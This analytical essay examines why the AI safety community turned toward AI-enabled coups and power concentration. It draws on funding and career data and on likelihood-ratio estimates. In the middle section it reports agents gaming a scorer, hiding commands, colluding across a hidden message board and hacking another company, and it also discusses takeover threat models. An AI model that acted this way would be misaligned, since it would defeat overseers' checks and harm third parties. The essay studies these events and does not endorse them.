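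The argument combines two observations that became common at different times. Clarke and colleagues' survey suggested that belief in a sudden jump was fading by 2020. The expectation that very capable AI might come soon spread mostly after ChatGPT. The complete argument was therefore available by about 2023, and the rise in concern that followed is close to what we would expect from a prompt response to it.

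Continuous progress should make human takeover more likely relative to AI takeover, because it gives plotters time and lets alignment researchers practise on weaker systems first. The effect of speed is less obvious, since faster progress leaves less time both for courts to restrain a president and for engineers to fix a model.

AI is doing a growing share of AI research, which also raises both risks. The coups report and Hadshar both predict that this will open large gaps between developers, and her worry depends on this forecast. She told 80,000 Hours that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she wouldn't be very concerned about *extreme* power concentration, only about the moderate kind already seen in history.

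Most of the evidence for the forecast came after the coups report. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged that May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. Automation on this scale could help one company pull ahead, and it removes engineers who might notice a model's secret loyalty or misalignment.

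So far, no company has released a model far ahead of its competitors'. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*, his newsletter for 19 November 2026, that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one broad index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another. Companies may have better models that they haven't released. Still, the two companies are this close after a year of rapid automation, which is evidence against the prediction that automation would quickly produce a single leader.

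### The turn in Washington

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Later that week he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate abuses inside federal departments. In the summer, some Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected the measure 99 to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

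These events came too late to have started the new work, since Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in the month of the inauguration. They did come early enough to influence 80,000 Hours, which moved power grabs near the top of its list in June 2025. People who worried about coups also had earlier reasons, including Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election.

Hutchinson's third reason has two parts. The first is that the federal government opposes safety legislation, which she thinks makes it easier for AI company executives to gain unusual power. Fewer rules on testing also make a misaligned model more likely to go unnoticed, so this opposition raises the risk from misaligned AI as well as the risk of human takeover. The second is the government's weaker respect for the separation of powers. This mainly raises the risk of human takeover, because a president who ignores Congress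 and the courts is much closer to the coup scenarios than to anything an AI system might do by itself.

The second part also looks more important in the one detailed set of estimates from people working on the problem. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a forum post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. A company has to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to stop it. The estimates are partly guesswork, as nonplus says, and their ranges are wide.

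### The fight over OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Hutchinson counts the fight at OpenAI among the causes of the shift that don't necessarily justify it. OpenAI had presented itself as a project to keep the world safe, and the fight showed people how much some of those involved wanted power. But anyone who already assumed that the leaders of such companies are ambitious should change their estimates very little after watching them act on that ambition, however vivid the experience.

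That seems slightly too strict. The crisis also showed that a board can have full legal authority over a chief executive and still be unable to use it. Anyone who had been counting on such boards to restrain a company had good reason to count on them less. The board was also responsible for stopping unsafe development, so its defeat should have raised people's estimates of the risks from both unsafe AI and concentrated power.

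How the board's attempt to remove Altman failed is more relevant to coups. He won because his staff refused to go along with the board. Employees had enormous leverage, as soldiers and officials do in the coups report, and they used it to save a leader. The next leader might have an AI workforce and not need employees' support. The crisis therefore illustrates how much still depended on people in 2023, but it is little evidence of what happens once that is no longer true. Its timing fits the start of work on coups better than that of any other event behind Hutchinson's second list.

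### Polarisation, coalitions and deference

Political division is on the second list because it makes defending democracy *feel* more urgent, but it could easily go on the first. Legislators who fear the other party more than they fear a lawless president are less likely to remove him, which makes a coup easier. Division counts as a reason, rather than a mere cause, if someone changed their mind because of that mechanism and not because the news was upsetting.

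The need for a wider coalition is a clearer case of something that could explain the shift without justifying it, since a message's popularity doesn't change the probability of a coup. In the spring of 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll. Job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. An organiser told the magazine that the protests that matter will be about problems like these, and he blamed the problems on unaccountable billionaires concentrating power in their companies. One of Hutchinson's commenters thought that public appeal might explain the whole shift.

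The dates make that unlikely. Transformer describes a field that preferred closed-door meetings to public campaigns for years and changed course only recently, well after the coups report. The early advice didn't read like campaign material either, since Hadshar avoided inflammatory wording and didn't try to recruit most of her readers. The coalition's needs could explain some of the growth in interest in 2026. Those needs also worry people who fear AI takeover, such as the commentator Anton Leicht, who told Transformer that a popular movement might drop existential risk from its demands.

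Deference is harder to date. A commenter credited MacAskill and Forethought with promoting these ideas since MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which would put the endorsement well before the new work. Another suggested that people had been persuaded by the argument that humanity could survive and still miss out on most of what makes a future good. Hutchinson answered that this argument had been around since the late 2010s, so people who had already read it should now update less on it than on news about alignment. But more people may have read it recently, or read it from someone they trusted.

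### What the agents did in 2026

Hutchinson's first reason looked weaker within weeks. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post on the first anniversary of the book of the same name, AI agents were already breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, the month she published. The post says they became more active on the internet in June and hacked other companies in July.

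The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, and each was supposed to work alone. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board in a software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat without being caught. Some risked failing their own task to learn something that would help the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent pretended to run one command while it ran another.

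Hutchinson had given cheating on a task as an example of a goal people can understand. These agents had the same goal, and it led them to break into another company. Investigators who read the agents' messages fully understood their motives, so understandable goals were less reassuring than Hutchinson had assumed.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), published in November 2026, contains three lectures in which Christiano says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He argues that current training produces models that want high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He also thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted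 takeover, and that the main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

Those two exceptions matter because critics of the takeover argument have always doubted that AI systems would seek power on that scale. The attack shows that agents will acquire unauthorised access, recruit one another and hide what they are doing for something as trivial as a test score. This is a small version of what instrumental convergence predicts, though it doesn't settle whether the critics are right.

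Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which claims no special knowledge of AI, sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and stresses that people can use such tools to do terrible damage. The point about volition matters less than it seems to, because a swarm of agents that breaks into companies whenever this might raise its score is dangerous even without anything like a will.

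The economist Joshua Gans is a more interesting case because he had argued beforehand that people should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down, and then really act on it. After the METR and Redwood investigation came out, Gans (2026) wrote in *It's worse* that the moment to act had come, much sooner than he had imagined.

A second piece of evidence is more ambiguous. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is bad news about the model, but the tests caught the problem and the company gave up a launch. By 19 November, though, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

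#### How much should this change?

New doubts about alignment should lower estimates of the risk of human takeover as well as raise estimates of the risk of AI takeover. The 23% in nonplus's post applies only if researchers solve alignment. Someone who thought they had an 80% chance of doing so would put the risk of human takeover at about 18%, before allowing for the chance that superintelligence never arrives. If the events of the summer reduced that person's confidence to 50%, the risk would fall to about 12%, even though nothing about presidents or companies had changed.

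A field that kept recruiting people to work on coups after July, rather than moving them to alignment, could still be responding sensibly to the evidence. Suppose AI takeover is again four times as likely as human takeover, that both would be equally bad, and that 20 to 40 people work on alignment and control for each person on power concentration. On the same assumption about crowding as before, a newcomer still does 5 to 10 times as much good on power concentration. If a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad, as Davidson suggested for the sake of argument, she does at most as much good there as on alignment, and perhaps half as much. Which problem she should choose depends much more on how bad a human takeover would be than on anything the agents did.

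One commenter on Hutchinson's post also pointed out that the two risks can make each other worse. A ruler who relies on AI to stay in power might give it more control, which would make an AI takeover easier. If this is right, worse news about alignment is partly a reason to worry *more* about would-be dictators.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 also gave people new reasons to think about who controls AI. Early in the year, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for power concentration. It is close to the coups report's most worrying case, in which a government wants military AI that answers to its leaders. The main obstacle in this dispute was a private company's terms of use.

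The government later took Anthropic's model Fable offline for a few weeks. At the start of July, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #175* that this set a precedent for ordering a model taken down on 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding. OpenAI was still waiting for clearance for GPT-5.6 and was talking about giving away 5% of the company, which he called "tribute". In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*).

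These events complicate Hutchinson's picture of weak US governance. Congress had passed few laws binding AI companies, yet the executive branch could shut down one of their products in an afternoon. That power makes it less likely that a company could overpower the government, but it also makes a head of government more dangerous, particularly if outsiders can't see the rules he applies. It might also help against a misaligned model, if officials use it well.

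On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A good auditor could find both secret loyalties and misaligned goals. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Trump said he would choose the person who oversees it. That makes it a much weaker check on the president than the independent groups that the coups report recommended.

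Voters provided some evidence in the other direction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* describes the November midterm elections as a success for Democrats and for supporters of AI regulation. Voters backed new restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 local and state votes on data centres with complete counts. Elections could still pressure both the president's party and the AI industry, though companies can move their data centres elsewhere.

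### Have priorities moved back?

Talk about AI takeover grew quickly after the METR and Redwood investigation came out on 26 August. Five days later, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 471* that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". He found the agents' communication and selflessness especially frightening. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. When Wiblin introduced Christiano's lectures for 80,000 Hours, he begged listeners who weren't yet working on the problem to "get off the sidelines".

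Most of these people had worried about misaligned AI for years, so their alarm shows an old concern getting stronger rather than a return to one they had dropped. 80,000 Hours kept misaligned AI first on its list throughout. Gans changed his mind, but he came from outside the safety community. A researcher or funder who had turned to power concentration and then gone back to alignment would be better evidence, but no prominent example stands out. The two surveys of the field's leaders took place in February, too early to reflect the attack.

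Concern about human power also continued. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounted the September warnings and still feared people who use AI to oppress others more than he feared AI itself. The post by nonplus appeared on 26 November, after Christiano's lectures. OpenAI now has a Strategic Futures team, founded on the idea that concentration of power is the largest long-term risk. Dean Ball launched the team's blog with *These Parchment Barriers*, which argues that states may soon be able to do without the cooperation of soldiers and taxpayers, although he was speaking only for himself.

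One strategy for preventing misalignment could itself concentrate power. The Center for AI Safety describes a disagreement among people trying to reduce AI risk: some want to convince developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities, while others want to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. The second strategy would give a favoured company the kind of advantage that the coups report warns about. Someone who supported it because the summer's events frightened her would need to worry about coups more than before, even if she was concerned only about AI takeover.

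## Which explanation does the record favour?

The safety community changed its opinions about power concentration faster than it moved people or money. Whether people and money moved slowly depends on what one expects, since researchers in every field tend to stay with what they know. Economists have measured the strength of this tendency in medicine and biology.

### How quickly do scientists change topic?

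The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to make a scientist change direction. He looked at how much each competition offered, how close its topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. He estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million, more than any of the NIH's common grants pays, to take on a project 30% different from her previous work.

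Closeness to earlier work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Grants also did not permanently change scientists' work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) compared applicants whose proposals were equally strong but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated NIH budget constraints. Winners published more papers, and on subjects closer to the target topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers adds that targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost, because more productive scientists apply for them.

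*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares 3,076 small research areas that lost an eminent life scientist (452 scientists in all, who died while still active) with about 31,000 similar areas whose leading scientists were alive. After a death, papers by the scientist's former coauthors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the area before. These newcomers worked on its central questions but drew on different literature. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers.

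Few of the stars held positions that let them keep outsiders out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH funding panel and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous scientist in her own field. The increase was also smaller in areas where researchers mostly worked with each other, at about 7% compared with 14%, although that difference could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and AI safety is much smaller than biomedicine and has one dominant funder.

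By these standards, the community wasn't slow once it started. 80,000 Hours took only 18 months to raise the problem to its highest rating. The one known public grant round was $4 million, which by Myers's estimate would be enough to persuade only one biomedical scientist to change research topic.

The neglect of AI-enabled coups before 2024 is harder to excuse. Biomedical scientists have laboratories and staff committed to a topic, whereas the coups report needed three people who already wrote about strategy for a living. So the difficulty of retraining can't explain why nobody wrote it sooner.

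### The five predictions

Path dependence predicts a long silence followed by a sudden change, which fits the gap of nearly seven years between Dafoe's agenda and the coups report. But many people did not expect very capable AI soon until ChatGPT appeared, and the delay from that point was about two years, much of which went into research and writing. Comparative advantage explains the timing of the report's work on secret loyalties, which became easier to study once researchers had experiments with deceptive models.

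Established members of the community wrote the founding documents, which is better explained by a response to evidence than by path dependence. This is nearly the opposite of what Azoulay and colleagues found, because the new ideas came from insiders while the field's leading figures were still around, and some of those figures encouraged them. This is evidence against the idea that leaders kept the subject out. It is weaker evidence about the engineers who make up much of the field and would find it harder to change subject.

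The coups report borrowed more from the takeover argument than the gradual disempowerment paper did, and 80,000 Hours gave coups higher priority than gradual disempowerment. A field that preferred topics close to its old one would produce this pattern, but the ranking could also be a sensible response to the disempowerment paper's lack of a concrete plan. The top-ranked profile also includes some slow economic routes to power, so it is not limited to coups.

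On a simple model that allocates people in proportion to expected harm, having 20 to 40 people on alignment and control for each person on power concentration makes sense only if AI takeover is 20 to 40 times as important. Davidson considers the two comparable. Even if a human takeover were equally likely and only a tenth as bad, the right ratio would be 10 to 1. So resources have shifted towards power concentration less than the arguments justify, at least as people who worry about coups see them. Path dependence predicts this, but so does fashion, and any organisation takes time to hire.

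Technical safety research, the older area, kept growing between 2022 and 2025. That would favour path dependence if the case for working on AI takeover had weakened in those years, but it is hard to say whether it had. Models got better at understanding what people want, which weakened the case, but dangerous AI also came to seem much closer, which strengthened it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the attack is enough to explain further growth after that without path dependence.

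### The case for each explanation

#### Responsiveness to evidence

Defenders of the community can argue that it changed its career advice too easily to have been stuck on its earlier path. About two months after the coups report came out, 80,000 Hours had moved the problem near the top of its list, and most of the leaders surveyed the following February wanted more resources for it. The defenders can also argue that the community was silent earlier because hardly anyone before 2023 expected AI to replace an army soon.

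AI that can replace an army can probably also defeat one, so anyone who thought such systems were too far off to study should have said the same about AI takeover, which already occupied much of the field. The best reply is that alignment needs more preparation, since it may take decades of technical research, while a legislature can pass a law on military AI in a year or two. That could justify putting most people on alignment first, but not having nobody work full-time on AI-enabled coups, because someone has to work out what the law should say.

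#### Path dependence

The delay is the main evidence for path dependence, and the way newcomers enter the field is a plausible mechanism. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Newcomers compete for the available mentors, who presumably know most about the field's established topics. Hiring works similarly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to check a stranger.

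The clearest example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. In 2024, the researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why academics had taken it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

But their example is about one technique crowding out others within technical research, and Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of this work. A topic can attract people for social reasons and still lose support later. The strict claim requires evidence that students wanted to study coups and gave up because they couldn't find a supervisor, and nothing here shows that.

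#### Comparative advantage

If the community works where its skills are most useful, it would probably start by auditing for secret loyalties and training AI systems to obey the law. Both are among the first research agendas that Hadshar recommends.

The community's skills don't explain why the gradual disempowerment paper came first, since it called for economists and historians, whom the community mostly lacked. A good match between skills and topic is also weak evidence about motive. Myers found that scientists strongly prefer topics close to their earlier work, and they probably would whether or not they could do the most good there.

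#### Fashion and deference

The people who argued for concern about power concentration, rated it and funded work on it know each other well. Some members of the community say it has followed its leaders before. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Hutchinson suspected that she was deferring to others on power concentration, and some of the leaders surveyed in February 2026 had read memos on the subject before they answered.

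Endorsement alone doesn't seem to have been enough, though. By 2020, Dafoe and Ord had both warned of lasting dictatorship, but hardly anyone changed jobs. This is an imperfect test because Ord was lukewarm about how likely such a dictatorship was, but it suggests that people wanted a detailed argument as well as a famous name. If the change were a fashion, it should also have reversed easily, but there was no visible rush away from power concentration when AI takeover dominated discussion in the autumn of 2026.

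### What insiders think happened

In 2024 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the community was plausibly "somewhat too focused" on misalignment, compared with misuse and concentration of power. The replies suggest why such doubts changed little. One reader expected most work against power concentration to backfire by spreading dangerous technology more widely. Another couldn't see how humans would control a superintelligence, so using one to seize power made no sense to him. People who believed this had a reason to ignore coups, not just a habit of doing so. It may have been a bad reason, since a plotter only has to think he is in control to attempt a coup.

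By the time Hadshar announced her profile, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, shared the doubt. In a comment on *New 80k problem profile*, the grantmaker wrote that power concentration seemed at least as great a risk as AI takeover, and wasn't sure that the community's historical choice to focus more on misalignment "has held up". The comment is consistent with the choice having been a good one at the time.

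The same comment contains some of the best evidence for path dependence in the strict sense. The grantmaker hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the problem by 2027, but expected "rough going for the first 50 people" because so much basic work remained. Takeover research got through that stage years ago, but on this problem, if the grantmaker is right, the first 50 people still have to do the work that will make it easier for those who follow.

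The grantmaker also invited people to apply for money to change careers. Myers knew of no grant in mainstream science meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. A funder that pays for career changes can weaken path dependence, although this one offered to fund moves into work on power concentration only after others had made the case for that work.

MacAskill sees the shift as partly a correction of lopsided resources, which fits both main explanations. A field that follows evidence corrects its imbalances, but something must have allowed this imbalance to become so large.

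None of these people was trying to distinguish path dependence from rival explanations, and two have a stake in the answer. MacAskill works at Forethought, which published the coups report, and the grantmaker was looking for applicants. Their agreement shows that criticism of the old allocation had become respectable among people with influence over money and careers, but it is much weaker evidence that the criticism was right.

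### A rough calculation

A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under two explanations. Here, the first explanation is that earlier choices substantially slowed the shift, and the second is that people simply followed the evidence. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Observation | Probability if history slowed the shift | Probability if people followed the evidence | Ratio |
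|---|---|---|---|
| Years pass with almost nobody working on coups | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Veterans write the founding documents | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Coups get more priority than gradual disempowerment | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Resources lag far behind opinion | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Takeover research keeps growing | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives

3 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 5.4.

Someone who started out undecided would then give the first explanation a probability of 5.4 / 6.4, or 84%.

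This is too confident, because multiplication assumes that the observations are independent once we know which explanation is true. They aren't. If work on coups began late for any reason at all, resources would still be far behind a year later, so the lag adds almost nothing to the delay. The growth of takeover research is largely the same fact seen from the other side. Setting both of those ratios to 1 leaves

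3 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25,

and the probability falls to 69%.

The answer also depends heavily on when the delay began. A wait of nearly seven years is surprising if people were following the evidence, but a wait of two years isn't. Keeping the other two ratios and changing only the one for delay gives these results:

| When the case became good enough to act on | Delay | Ratio for the delay | Probability that history slowed the shift |
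|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, with Dafoe's agenda | Nearly 7 years | 3 | 69% |
| 2021, with Critch's story | About 4 years | 1.5 | 53% |
| 2023, once many people expected powerful AI soon | About 2 years | 0.75 | 36% |

Two people who agree about everything that happened can still disagree about path dependence if only one of them thinks Dafoe's agenda was reason enough to act. The date by which the field should have acted also depends on the size of the response. Dafoe's agenda was enough to justify paying two or three people to develop the idea, but not moving a tenth of the field to work on it.

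### Following the evidence with an inherited workforce

The calculation treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive, but each could be true of different people. Suppose a field has 1,000 people, all working on takeover, and new evidence shows that a quarter of the field should work on power concentration. From then on, a quarter of newcomers do so, nobody already in the field switches, and the field grows by 25% a year.

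After three years, 238 of the field's 1,953 people, or 12%, work on power concentration. That is about half the share the evidence justifies, and the share doesn't reach 20% until the eighth year. The newcomers' choices follow the evidence perfectly, but the totals still reflect the field's old choices, so the two measures support different conclusions about the field.

In this example, the past doesn't affect what newcomers choose, so its influence on the field's overall makeup fades as the field grows. This is inertia, which is weaker than path dependence in Arthur's sense, where newcomers choose to work on AI takeover partly because so many people already do. The shortage of jobs and mentors in power concentration suggests that this happens to some extent, but nobody can say how much without figures on what each year's entrants chose and why.

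Deference and evidence can also work together. A student who starts working on power concentration because MacAskill recommends it is deferring to him, but MacAskill may have reached his own view by weighing the arguments, in which case the student is responding to the evidence indirectly. This works well if MacAskill is right, but if he is wrong, everyone who defers to him makes the same mistake.

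A mixture of explanations best fits the record. Strategy researchers and career advisers responded fairly quickly to detailed arguments once somebody had written them, but earlier choices help to explain why so few people had been writing them and why most of the field still works on other problems.

### Harmless, regrettable or avoidable?

History may have shaped most of the field's work without doing harm, which would be *first-degree* path dependence. The record doesn't rule this out. If alignment is as hard as the events of summer 2026 suggest, well-informed people starting afresh might still assign most researchers to work on misaligned AI. Many of those researchers also have skills that would help detect a secret loyalty.

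The grantmaker's doubt about whether the choice has held up fits second-degree path dependence, in which people later regret a choice that was sensible when they made it. This is probably the fairest description of the founders' choice, since they knew much less in 2000 or 2014 about who would build advanced AI and how fast it would arrive.

The case for *third-degree*, or avoidable, path dependence is narrower but quite strong, because the danger had been described in print by 2018 and researching it would have been cheap. At $200,000 a year each, three researchers could have worked on coups for two years for $1.2 million. Spending on the worst AI risks was about $50 million in 2020 alone, so this would have displaced very little other work.

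A critic would still have to show that the work would have been worth more than what it displaced. An early report might have changed nothing, because AI companies had no military contracts of this kind to rewrite and few people outside the field were listening. But when Anthropic and the Department of War fell out over autonomous weapons in early 2026, the most detailed public account of the danger was less than a year old. Several more years would have given lawyers and officials time to turn its proposals into contract terms. That extra time seems worth $1.2 million, though this is a counterfactual judgement.

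### Was it right to move?

Even if the AI safety community had moved towards power concentration for good reasons, that wouldn't show that the problem deserves its new rank, because a community can respond promptly to an argument that turns out to be wrong.

One weak point is the question of how bad extreme power concentration would be. Hadshar wrote in *New 80k problem profile* that she was most persuaded by common sense and her dislike of a universe with a single dominant actor, which she called "very woolly". She also described an argument that any dictator would eventually reflect on morality and pursue the good, and a counterargument that a lone ruler might be eccentric or never reflect.

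A commenter there was more optimistic than either. He argued that people's desire for personal luxury is quickly satisfied. Someone who controlled a galaxy could fulfil every selfish wish with a tiny part of it, and even a mild concern for others would decide what happened to the rest. This assumes that the winners want comfort and are otherwise kind. People who plot coups may want obedience or the defeat of their enemies, and those desires are not satisfied so quickly.

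How many people should work on the problem depends heavily on the answer. The few dozen already doing so might be nearly enough if most winners would be generous. But if a single ruler would probably waste most of the future's potential value, the tenfold increase the grantmaker hoped for would be a modest start.
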